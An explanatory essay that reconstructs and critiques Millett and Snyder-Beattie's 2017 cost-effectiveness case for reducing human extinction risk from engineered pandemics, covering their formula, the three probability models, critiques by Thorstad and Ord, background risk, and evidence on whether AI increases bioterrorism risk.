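# Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost-effectiveness case for preventing human extinction from engineered disease

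## The argument, its formula and what it found

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) is an article in *Health Security* about how much it is worth paying to slightly reduce the risk of human extinction from engineered disease. They multiply a very small probability of extinction by the years of human life it would destroy, including those of future generations. They conclude that reducing this risk costs far less per year of life saved than preventing small biological attacks, even with low estimates of the probability.

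Piers Millett was a senior research fellow and Andrew Snyder-Beattie the director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, according to the programme for the institute's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017). Snyder-Beattie presented the work at this side event in Geneva in December 2017, during a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The institute had announced the article together with two companion articles. In one, Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that human technology is more likely than a natural pandemic to cause a global biological catastrophe. In the other, Snyder-Beattie and two colleagues proposed that laboratories doing dangerous influenza experiments should buy insurance against the harm or include the risk in the price of the research.

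An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count extinction, including extinction that follows a collapse of society. They address a sceptic who grants that engineered disease might kill everyone but thinks this so improbable that spending money to prevent it is a waste. They reply using expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, and do not try to persuade the sceptic that the probability is high. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives has an expected loss of a thousand lives. A small chance of a large enough loss can therefore outweigh a near-certain minor one.

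Matheny (2007) had already argued, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, that the value of all future human lives could justify spending against very unlikely events, using asteroid impacts as his example. By Millett and Snyder-Beattie's account, he found that a $1 billion asteroid deflection system would cost about $2.50 per life-year saved (a life-year is one year of one person's life). Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* later built directly on Matheny's work. The 2017 article applies Matheny's method to biology and measures extinction on the same scale as the crimes, terrorist attacks and acts of war that biosecurity agencies already worry about.

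### The formula

The whole calculation fits on one line:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the protection, N is the number of events of a given kind expected in a century without it, L is the number of life-years lost in one such event, and R is the fraction by which the protection reduces the risk. N × L is the expected loss over the century, and multiplying it by R gives the number of life-years the protection is expected to save. Dividing C by that number gives the cost per life-year saved, so a lower result means better value.

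For common events, N is a count. For extinction, which can happen only once, N is a probability, so an N of 0.02 means a 2% chance within the century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that chance in three ways, from an expert survey (Model 1), a laboratory-risk assessment (Model 2) and an extrapolation from past wars and terrorist attacks (Model 3). They count each death in an ordinary attack as 50 lost life-years. For extinction they set L at 10¹⁶ life-years, rounded down from the total for ten billion people living for another 1.6 million years. They sometimes call their unit the quality-adjusted life-year, the usual measure in health economics, but they don't adjust for quality in their calculations.

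### What the money buys

The US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no study that had measured how much such spending reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic. They instead used estimates from the World Bank's *People, Pathogens and Our Planet* (2012) that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics.

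Both figures are less certain in the World Bank's original analysis. The cost estimate covered only the control of zoonotic diseases, which pass between animals and people, in 139 developing countries, not health systems in general. It assumed that rich countries already met the standards and left out wildlife services for lack of data. The 20% was the most pessimistic of three assumed levels of success, not a forecast. The Bank's economists calculated the return on the investment if the programme prevented 20%, 50% or all of the expected outbreak losses. "At least 20%" therefore fairly describes the figure's place in the Bank's table, but no evidence from actual programmes supports it.

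Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend the cost estimate to $250 billion for a century of protection, assuming that maintenance costs less than construction and that the system needs occasional upgrades. The Bank expected that a similar level of spending would be needed after the first five years. The disagreement hardly matters, since $250 billion over a century averages $2.5 billion a year, which is within the Bank's range.

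Cost estimates made since COVID-19 are much higher. The World Bank's *Prevent rather than fight the next pandemic with a One Health approach* (2022) put prevention alone at $10.3 billion to $11.5 billion a year, and the World Health Organization and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022) put preparedness as a whole at $31.1 billion. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) set a minimum of $110 billion to $220 billion, which covers all countries and includes existing spending. At $31.1 billion a year, every cost per life-year in the 2017 article would rise about twelvefold, unless the bigger programme also removed more of the risk.

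R is the weakest of the four quantities. For bioterrorism and biological warfare, Millett and Snyder-Beattie keep the Bank's 20% and apply it to deaths. They reason that good health systems help against outbreaks of any origin. Doctors identify the agent sooner, officials can order social distancing, and treating symptoms can lower the death rate even without a vaccine. For extinction, they cut R to 1%, because whoever built a pathogen capable of killing everyone would probably have designed it to defeat medical countermeasures. The 1% is a relative reduction, so it would lower a 2% risk to 1.98%.

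The 1% figure for extinction is an assumption. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it conservative, and it is certainly lower than the 20% for ordinary attacks, but nobody has shown that the true figure isn't a hundredth as large, or zero. The makeup of the package gives a reason to doubt both figures. The World Bank assigned 45% of the money to animal health, 41% to human health and the rest to joint planning and communication, and it justified the investment by arguing that authorities should catch a disease in animals before it reaches people. A pathogen that someone releases directly into a city skips that stage. Laboratories and surveillance staff would still be useful against it, but much of the veterinary spending would not.

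### Two rows by hand, and the rest

Take what the authors call a disaster, a biological attack at the upper end of what the history of state warfare records. They expect one per century and enter 10,000 to 100,000 deaths for it. At 50 life-years per death, the larger figure gives a loss of 5 million life-years. The package averts 20% of that, or 1 million life-years, and $250 billion divided by 1 million is $250,000 per life-year. With 10,000 deaths the answer is ten times worse, $2.5 million. (Elsewhere in the article the authors describe disasters as killing thousands to tens of thousands. The larger numbers in the table make ordinary biosecurity look better, so the slip works against their own conclusion.)

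For extinction, the lower end of Model 2 gives the least favourable estimate of all, with N at 0.0000016, or about one chance in 600,000 over the century. Multiplying N by 10¹⁶ gives an expected loss of 16 billion life-years. The package averts 1% of that loss, or 160 million life-years, at a cost of $1,562.50 each, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie round to $1,600. Preventing extinction costs less per life-year because L is two billion times larger than in the worst disaster, which outweighs both the tiny N and the smaller R.

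| Threat | N: expected events in a century | L: loss per event | R | Cost per life-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 deaths | 20% | $25 million–$250 million |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 deaths | 20% | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 deaths | 20% | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, Model 1 | 0.0005–0.02 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, Model 2 | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
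| Extinction, Model 3 | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10¹⁶ life-years | 1% | $18–$50 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude from these figures that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity, and possibly a million times more. The table supports the lower bound, since the lowest cost in the disaster cases, $250,000, is 160 times the highest cost in the extinction cases, $1,562.50.

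### Does the ranking depend on the $250 billion?

The authors say that it does not. A cheaper programme that reduced all the risks by similar amounts would improve every row equally and leave the order alone. The algebra bears them out. Dividing the cost per life-year for disasters by the cost per life-year for extinction gives

(N × L × R for extinction) / (N × L × R for disasters)

and C has disappeared. Anyone who thinks the true bill is ten times larger can still accept the ranking.

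The remaining term in the expression is the ratio between the two values of R, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie set at 1 to 20 without evidence for either number. With the 20% held fixed, R for extinction would have to fall to about 0.006%, or 1% divided by 160, for the least favourable extinction row to only tie with the most favourable disaster row. Under the lower end of Model 3, the tie comes at 0.0002%. Health systems could also do much more against ordinary attacks than the two authors suppose, but even a package that prevented every disaster would cost at least $50,000 per life-year saved, some thirty times the cost in the least favourable extinction row.

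The ranking holds even if the estimate of R is far off, but not if R is zero, which is a real possibility for this package. If the only pathogens that could end humanity are ones designed to get past clinics, laboratories and quarantine, then better clinics and laboratories would do nothing to stop them, however large L is.

Another difficulty is that each row of the table includes the full $250 billion, although a government would get all the benefits listed for a single payment. The table therefore divides up the benefits of one purchase rather than comparing rival programmes. A policymaker choosing between a programme against extinction and one against terrorism would need a separate price for each. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that there are surely cheaper ways to stop small attacks, such as specialised police work or closer surveillance of likely perpetrators. They answer that cheaper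 ways to prevent extinction probably exist too, since governments have neglected the problem. This is plausible, but it is a guess about programmes that nobody had costed. Their ranking still sets a demanding target, because a dedicated programme that cut disasters by 20% would have to cost no more than $1.6 billion over the century, or $16 million a year, to match even the worst extinction row.

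Natural pandemics are the more serious rival, but the table has no row for them. The omission is odd because the package comes from a report about preventing them. The World Bank gives figures for a severe influenza pandemic, which would kill 71 million people and occur about once in a hundred years. With those figures, 50 life-years per death and an R of 20%, the formula gives roughly $350 per life-year. The G20 High Level Independent Panel quotes an estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill about 2.5 million people a year on average, which lowers the result to $100. Both results are probably somewhat too low, because many of the people who die in such pandemics are old and have fewer than 50 years to lose.

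Even so, at $350 per life-year, preventing ordinary pandemics is more than four times as cost-effective as preventing extinction at the lower end of Model 2. In that case, preventing extinction accounts for less than a fifth of the life-years the package saves. Under Model 1, preventing extinction is still far more cost-effective. It also remains ahead under Model 3, but its advantage at the lower end shrinks from 5,000-fold against disasters to about sevenfold against pandemics, and R for extinction would need to fall only to 0.14% to erase it. The claim that extinction dominates is therefore very secure when the comparison is with small attacks, which kill few people, but much less secure when it is with ordinary pandemics, the main thing that health systems exist to prevent. However, at $350 per life-year, the package is easy to justify even without counting extinction.

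### What the authors recommended

Because their estimates are so uncertain, Millett and Snyder-Beattie want further research on the risk before governments commit large sums, and they do not ask anyone to spend the $250 billion. They suggest studying the risk through epidemic modelling, red-teaming (in which experts play the attacker), and research on species that disease has driven extinct. They also want contingency plans for the worst case. They point out that no government has a clear way to turn a large share of the world's economy towards fighting a disease, and that small experiments could show how to do it. One of their examples is paying people or companies a bounty for avoiding influenza for a year while keeping essential services such as power and sanitation running.

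Millett and Snyder-Beattie would shift money within existing biosecurity budgets from defences against single pathogens to broad-spectrum ones. These include vaccine templates that scientists can adapt quickly, and diagnostic tools that can recognise an unfamiliar pathogen from its genetic sequence before anyone has symptoms. Such tools make more sense than standard clinics against an attacker who plans around known treatments or releases several agents at once. But the paper gives no C or R for these measures, so the case for them rests on judgement rather than on the table.

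The other main proposal is political, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie put great weight on preventing a biological arms race. They regard the Biological Weapons Convention as fragile after its review conference nearly collapsed in December 2016. The convention's support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. They note that increasing the number of people working to control biological weapons by several orders of magnitude would still cost much less than rebuilding the world's health systems.

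Millett and Snyder-Beattie ask for more investment in preventing improbable disasters on the largest scale, in addition to existing health programmes rather than in place of them. Much existing health spending also lowers existential risk, and some of it is exceptionally cost-effective. Eradicating smallpox cost about $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars and probably saved millions of lives. If it saved only two million, at 50 years each, it cost $15 per life-year, slightly less than the best result in Model 3.

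## How likely is extinction from engineered disease?

The formula requires the probability of human extinction from engineered disease, an event nobody has observed. The three estimates of N range from about one in 600,000 to one in 50, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer them only as first guesses for comparing orders of magnitude.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie begin with reasons to doubt that disease could cause human extinction. A disease that killed everyone would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and escape detection and treatment. They can name only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island. The worst human case they cite is that of the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. The same loss worldwide would still leave about 150 million people alive. Each estimate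 of extinction risk therefore depends on an outcome worse than the deadliest epidemics on record, either a disease that kills the last few per cent or a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

### Model 1: a survey

Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave informal estimates of the chance of various disasters before 2100. Their median estimate for human extinction was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one.

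Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the survey's two medians as a range for N, from 0.0005 to 0.02. But the 0.0005 is the respondents' estimate for natural pandemics, which they thought were forty times less likely than engineered ones to cause human extinction. The survey gives only one estimate for engineered disease, 2%, and the $5 per life-year at the expensive end of Model 1 is based on the estimate for natural pandemics.

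The survey has the advantage that respondents estimated exactly the quantity the formula needs. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the answers as probably very subjective and unreliable. Nobody corrected for who chose to respond or calibrated the respondents beforehand by checking whether things they call 2% likely happen about 2% of the time. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably also find such catastrophes more plausible than other experts do.

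A better survey would fix only part of this, because there will never be a set of extinction outcomes to check forecasts against. In the related field of AI risk, the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unsolved problem. It adds that groups of human experts diverge, so even the human baseline is uncertain.

### Model 2: laboratory accidents

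Model 2 starts from a risk assessment that the US government commissioned after controversial experiments on influenza. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote it, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie take from it a chance of 0.002% to 0.1% a year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States starts a global pandemic. They then multiply three times:

(0.002% to 0.1%) × 2 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

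The doubling covers deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious a risk as accidents. The factor of four covers the rest of the world, assuming that a quarter of the research is American and that foreign laboratories are equally safe. Together, they give a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. At the upper end, a pandemic of this origin within a century is slightly more likely than not. Multiplying by the share of such pandemics that would lead to extinction gives an N of 0.0000016 to 0.00008 over a century.

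Millett and Snyder-Beattie give no source for the one in 10,000 figure, which they call somewhat arbitrary but also excessively conservative. They mean it to cover cases such as scientists who intend harm or a civilisation that collapses for good. The philosopher David Thorstad criticised this step in a blog series arguing that leading writers on existential risk overestimate it. He devoted Part 12 to the 2017 article and restated the objection in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* (Thorstad 2023). There he points out that the government report runs to a thousand pages without mentioning existential risk, and that the largest death toll it models is 80 million, about 1% of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite an estimate of up to a billion deaths, which is still far short of extinction.

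Thorstad is right that the report doesn't support the last factor, but that doesn't show that one in 10,000 is too high. He disputes a similar figure for natural pandemics by arguing that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that we should instead imagine 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19, and ask how many would kill over half or over 90% of the people they infect. This is a better way to think about Model 2 as well, but neither side has an answer to the commenter's question. The guess matters a lot because N is proportional to it. If the true share were one in ten million, the least favourable cost in Model 2 would rise to $1.6 million per life-year, which is no better than ordinary biosecurity.

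Model 2 also leaves out state weapons programmes, which makes its result too low. It covers only one type of research and its misuse.

### Model 3: extrapolating from attacks and wars

Small attacks and wars are common and large ones rare, and researchers have found that the numbers fall off in a regular way known as a power law. The chance that an event exceeds a size x is

P(size > x) = x⁻ᵃ

where the exponent a sets how quickly large events become rarer. With an exponent of 0.5, each tenfold increase in size makes an event about three times less likely, whether the step is from 10 to 100 or from 10 million to 100 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend this line to 5 billion deaths.

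For terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an exponent of 0.5, so the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is 5,000,000,000⁻⁰·⁵, or 0.000014. They assume that there is one attack a year and that 10% of attacks on this scale would lead to extinction, for example because society breaks down. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. For war they use an exponent of 0.41, so about 0.0001 of wars kill more than 5 billion people. They assume that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons are responsible for 10% of wars on this scale, and that 10% of those lead to extinction. This gives a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Over a century, N is 0.00014 from terrorism and 0.00005 from war.

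They call the method naive, and small changes to the inputs move the answer a long way.

The terrorism exponent comes from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), which covers attacks since 1968. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports an exponent of 1.5, give or take 0.2, with a minimum size of one casualty. That exponent describes the chance of an event of a given size. Subtracting one gives the exponent for exceeding that size, so 0.5 is correct. The trouble is that the estimate is based on only 19 events. It also measures size as injured plus killed, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the exponent for deaths. The largest event is the sarin attack on Tokyo, with 5,012 casualties, a number that Clauset and colleagues describe as erroneously high. The other 18 events average about 11 casualties each. Sarin is also a chemical and cannot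 spread from person to person.

The assumption of one attack a year is also high, because it comes from lists that include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. The 19 events with casualties occurred over 38 years, or about one every two years. The choice of data matters more than any of this. For deaths in terrorist attacks of all kinds, Clauset and colleagues' figures imply an exponent of 1.38, at which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack 24 times less likely, rather than three times.

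The war estimate contains a slip in the opposite direction. The exponent of 0.41 comes from Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*, who fitted a line to 97 wars between states from 1820 to 1997. His data count a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, but the formula x⁻⁰·⁴¹ treats the smallest war as one with a single death. Starting the line at 1,000 raises the estimate 17-fold. (Cederman's own equation includes a constant that would raise it 19-fold, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie leave it out.)

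A steeper exponent offsets part of that increase. Cederman found an exponent of 0.57 for wars among European great powers from 1495 to 1965. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, obtained 0.53 with more careful statistical methods, using only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. His exponent and starting point give an estimate about four times the published one.

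| Assumptions | Share of events above 5 billion deaths | N: chance of extinction in a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorism, exponent 0.5 (as published) | 0.0014% | 0.00014 |
| Terrorism, exponent 0.6 | 0.00015% | 0.000015 |
| Terrorism, exponent 0.7 | 0.000016% | 0.0000016 |
| Terrorism, exponent 0.3 | 0.12% | 0.012 |
| War, exponent 0.41, from 1 death (as published) | 0.011% | 0.00005 |
| War, exponent 0.41, from 1,000 deaths | 0.18% | 0.0009 |
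| War, exponent 0.53, from 7,061 deaths | 0.043% | 0.0002 |

Raising the terrorism exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the estimate about ninefold, and Clauset and colleagues' margin of error is 0.2 in either direction. Across that margin, lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the estimate from the bottom of Model 2's range to more than half of the survey's 2%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range for Model 3, whose ends differ by a factor of less than three, badly understates this uncertainty.

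These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the recorded data. Five billion deaths is 300 times the battle deaths of the Second World War and a million times the largest casualty count in the chemical and biological data. A power law has no upper limit, but the human population does, and other curves fit the recorded wars about as well while giving different answers for much larger ones. Clauset notes that uncertainty tends to be greatest at the upper end of such distributions, which is the only part that matters for extinction. The data do support Millett and Snyder-Beattie's more modest point that a few extreme events account for most of the deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused the great majority of US terrorism deaths, and wars between great powers caused most war deaths. This is a good reason to plan for attacks much worse than the typical one, but it doesn't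 establish how likely extinction is.

### Which way does the uncertainty point?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Better vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance could make the true risk far lower, and an arms race or a great-power war could make it far higher. They argue that this uncertainty should worry us more. An estimate close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is mistaken.

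The arithmetic is correct, but the highest estimate largely determines the result. Someone who gives the 2008 survey a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, gets an N of 0.002, which is 14 times the upper figure in Model 3. The result therefore depends on how much credence the high estimates deserve, and an informal poll of conference participants doesn't deserve much. Thorstad adds that probabilities can be far smaller than people intuitively allow, such as one in ten billion, and that anyone who proposes a larger figure should argue for it.

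Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other reason for thinking their estimates too low is that Models 2 and 3 rely on past data. The models therefore leave out what they regard as the main source of future danger, technology that would let many more people build advanced biological weapons. They say the astronomer Martin Rees puts the chance of human extinction at 50%, largely because of such technologies. They leave this out of the calculation because it would rest on much more contentious arguments.

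Other writers have since put the risk near or above the survey's figure. According to Thorstad, leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) estimate a 1% to 3.3% chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100. These figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction. The highest is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 in *The Precipice*. Thorstad examined Ord's case in detail and found familiar facts about laboratory escapes and weapons programmes, but hardly any argument for why they support an estimate of one in 30.

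The sceptics' main argument is that mass-casualty weapons are much harder to make than these writers assume. Thorstad cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who consider it a myth that terrorists seek biological weapons to cause mass casualties. They expect any real attack to involve an imperfect pathogen and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the Soviet programme as evidence that states will apply advanced science to disease, but Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who judged that its 20 years of work never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also says that the research record contradicts Millett and Snyder-Beattie's claim that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted biological weapons in order to cause extinction.

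Thorstad overstates his case when he calls this scepticism the expert consensus, because he relies on a few papers and panels and cites no survey of the field. A commenter on his post made the more basic objection that what amateurs can do today is a poor guide to what they will be able to do in 2085, which nobody can observe yet. The objection is fair, since the survey and Ord both gave probabilities for the whole period to 2100. But it also weakens the case for high estimates, because a danger that nobody can yet observe provides no basis for choosing 3% over 0.003%.

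The risk also depends on who the attackers would be. According to Montague (2023), Sandberg and Nelson argued in 2020 that the spread of biotechnology has created so many potential attackers that together they make up most of the danger, even though each is a tiny threat. Montague answers that a weapon with very severe consequences would require a research programme large enough for intelligence agencies to detect. If he is right, the risk of extinction comes mainly from states and other large organisations, and the number of amateurs matters little. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that states might build such weapons as a deterrent. Ord makes the same suggestion, and Thorstad replies to him that nuclear weapons are already a deterrent and are much easier to aim.

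### Does AI raise the risk?

The most concrete argument that the past is a poor guide concerns AI, which might give unskilled people the expertise they lack. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI judges attacks by lone individuals very unlikely at present because of three technical barriers: knowledge, laboratory skill and operational planning. It proposes thresholds for recognising when AI systems have begun to weaken these barriers.

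Assessments of the biological risk from AI have changed quickly. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* recounts that in December 2024, a review by researchers from several universities and companies concluded that current AI models posed no immediate risk. The review had cited OpenAI's own testing, but by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment.

A controlled trial tested the laboratory barrier directly by having participants carry out a series of virology tasks, some with the help of AI models and some with only the internet. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.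 Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than the AI.

In this trial, the AI models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and developers have since released stronger models. The trial also tested only beginners, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained virologist or a state programme. That question matters more if Montague is right about who could build the worst weapons.

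Practitioners are fairly calm about the near term. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked: Why are Attacks So Rare?*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, reports that biological weapons are difficult to make and that coming developments in AI may change this less than people expect. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the continuing disagreement among informed people to the lack of any real AI-enabled attack to learn from.

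Even a clear finding that AI helps amateurs would not translate directly into a probability of extinction. In Model 3, the terrorism estimate rises in proportion to the number of attacks, so AI would have to make attacks about 140 times as frequent to raise it to the survey's 2%. AI could have the same effect with far fewer attacks if it made the worst ones deadlier, but a trial of beginners' laboratory skills cannot measure that.

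## How much future does extinction destroy?

After rounding, L stands for a population of ten billion lasting a million years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie base that timescale on other species. *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, lasted about 1.6 million years, and a typical mammal species lasts one to two million. They could have chosen a far longer timescale, since the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years.

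Nearly all of these life-years belong to people who don't exist yet. Seven billion living people, with 50 years left apiece, account for only about one part in 29,000 of L. The calculation therefore assumes that future lives count in full. Millett and Snyder-Beattie defend this by pointing out that most in-depth philosophical work gives future generations no less inherent value. But the calculation also assumes that it is a loss if future people are never born. Someone can care as much about a person born in the year 3000 as about a neighbour and still reject this second assumption. Philosophers who defend neutrality reject it, because they hold that adding happy people does not in itself make the world better. On their view extinction is still terrible for the people it kills, but most of the life-years in L don't count as a loss.

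### What later risk does to L

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the premise but disputes the estimate of how much future extinction destroys. Stopping an engineered pandemic does not secure the next million years if a nuclear war ends humanity three centuries later. He argues that the 2017 article ignores this background risk, meaning the risks that a programme does not reduce.

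The effect is easy to work out. Ten billion people live 10¹² life-years in a century. Let r be the later risk, meaning the average chance of extinction in each century after this one. If humanity gets through this century, it has a chance of 1 − r of getting through the next, (1 − r)² of getting through the next two, and so on. Counting this century as well, the expected number of life-years is

10¹² × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …) = 10¹² / r

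An r of 20% gives an expected five centuries, and an r of 1% gives a hundred. Now let b be the chance that disease ends humanity this century, which is the N of the original formula. Cutting b by 1% of its value raises the chance of survival by 0.01b, which adds 10¹² × 0.01b / r life-years. Dividing $250 billion by that gives

cost per life-year = $25 × r / b

With the survey's b of 2%, the cost is $250 if later risk is 20% a century and $0.125 if it is 0.01%. The second figure exactly matches the article's because a million years is 10,000 centuries, which is how long a species lasts on average if it faces a one-in-10,000 risk each century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore implicitly assume that later risk from all causes averages 0.01% a century.

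That is a strong assumption to combine with Model 1. If engineered disease stayed as dangerous as it is now, r would be at least b, and the cost would be at least $25. For the cost to be 12 cents, a 2% risk has to become at least 200 times smaller after this century.

Thorstad also unfairly accuses the article of focusing on cumulative risk, the total risk over all future centuries, and says that it values a 1% cut in biological risk across all of them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie evaluate one century of protection, and their N is the chance of extinction within it. Surviving that century is worth 10¹⁶ life-years if the expected future contains that many, but they need to argue that it does.

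Thorstad recalculates the costs for both readings. For a 1% cut in every century, the cost is about $25 × r²/b.

| | As published | Cut in every century, r = 1% | Cut in every century, r = 20% | Cut in this century, r = 1% | Cut in this century, r = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | $0.125–$5 | $0.25–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $13–$500 | $250–$10,000 |
| Model 2 | $31–$1,600 | $30–$1,500 | $12,500–$625,000 | $3,000–$150,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million |
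| Model 3 | $18–$50 | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $1,800–$5,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

The upper costs for Model 1 are ten times those in the working-paper version of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (*Ethics*, 2024), because the working paper misprints the model's lower estimate of N as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. The columns for a cut in risk in this century alone are the relevant ones, because nobody proposed that $250 billion would buy permanent protection.

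Thorstad compares the results with the best global health charities, which cost about $100 per life-year, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that they save a life for several thousand dollars. If later risk is 20%, every estimate is above $100. The conclusion that preventing extinction is more cost-effective than preventing small attacks holds up better, since only Model 2 reaches $250,000 per life-year, the low end of the range for ordinary biosecurity. Work on natural pandemics costs roughly $350 per life-year, less than every estimate in the last column except the low end of Model 1's range.

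Oddly, pessimism about humanity's future weakens the case for preventing any particular catastrophe, because it implies there is less future to save. The people who most want to reduce existential risk tend to give the highest estimates of it, and those estimates weaken their own case unless they expect the risk to fall.

### Will the risk stay high?

Toby Ord, who made the same observation about pessimism in *The Precipice*, replied to Thorstad in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He thinks it is reasonable to expect humanity to last as long as a typical species, and that the assumption that risk will stay high forever is more contentious. But the lifespans of other species reflect natural dangers such as asteroids, climate and disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie are worried about engineered disease, which no other mammal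 has created, so we can't infer from the fossil record that the danger will pass.

Ord's better argument is that uncertainty about r makes the expected future longer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that later risk is 0.01% a century and a 99% chance that it is 20%. The expected future is then

0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 5 ≈ 105 centuries

With b at 2%, the cost per life-year is about $12 instead of $250. About 95% of the value comes from the 1% chance. Ord gives the example of the nautilus, whose family has survived for some 500 million years. A one-in-400 chance of humanity lasting that long would alone make the article's figure of a million years an underestimate.

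A commenter on *the discount rate is not zero*, another Forum post, points to the same effect in economics. The climate economist Martin Weitzman showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate determines the average over long periods, because the higher rates soon stop contributing to it. Another commenter objects that Weitzman never justified averaging over the possible discount factors. That objection may matter when the rate applies to money, but when the rate represents the risk of extinction, averaging is how one calculates the chance of survival under several hypotheses.

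The time of perils hypothesis holds that extinction risk is high now and will soon fall to a lasting low level. If it is true, background risk hardly matters. For example, suppose the risk is 20% in each of this century and the next two, and 0.01% per century after that. If humanity survived this century, it could then expect another 6,400 centuries, and Model 1's best case would cost about 20 cents per life-year.

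*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a Forum post criticising Thorstad, gives several reasons to take such a future seriously. Some dangers accompany a single transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, and do not return every century. Some suspected dangers may not exist, in which case later centuries add no risk from them. Space settlement, or a benign AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals, might remove most of the remaining risk. The author puts the chance that something will secure long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement. The argument about transitions is not very reassuring for engineered disease, because knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go away. The risk falls for good only if defences stay permanently ahead of that knowledge.

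Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis "probably false". The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. In December 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog extended this argument, saying that if an estimate of 10⁵² future people has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. Making survival a hundred times less valuable would only reduce that to the equivalent of 10⁴⁶ people.

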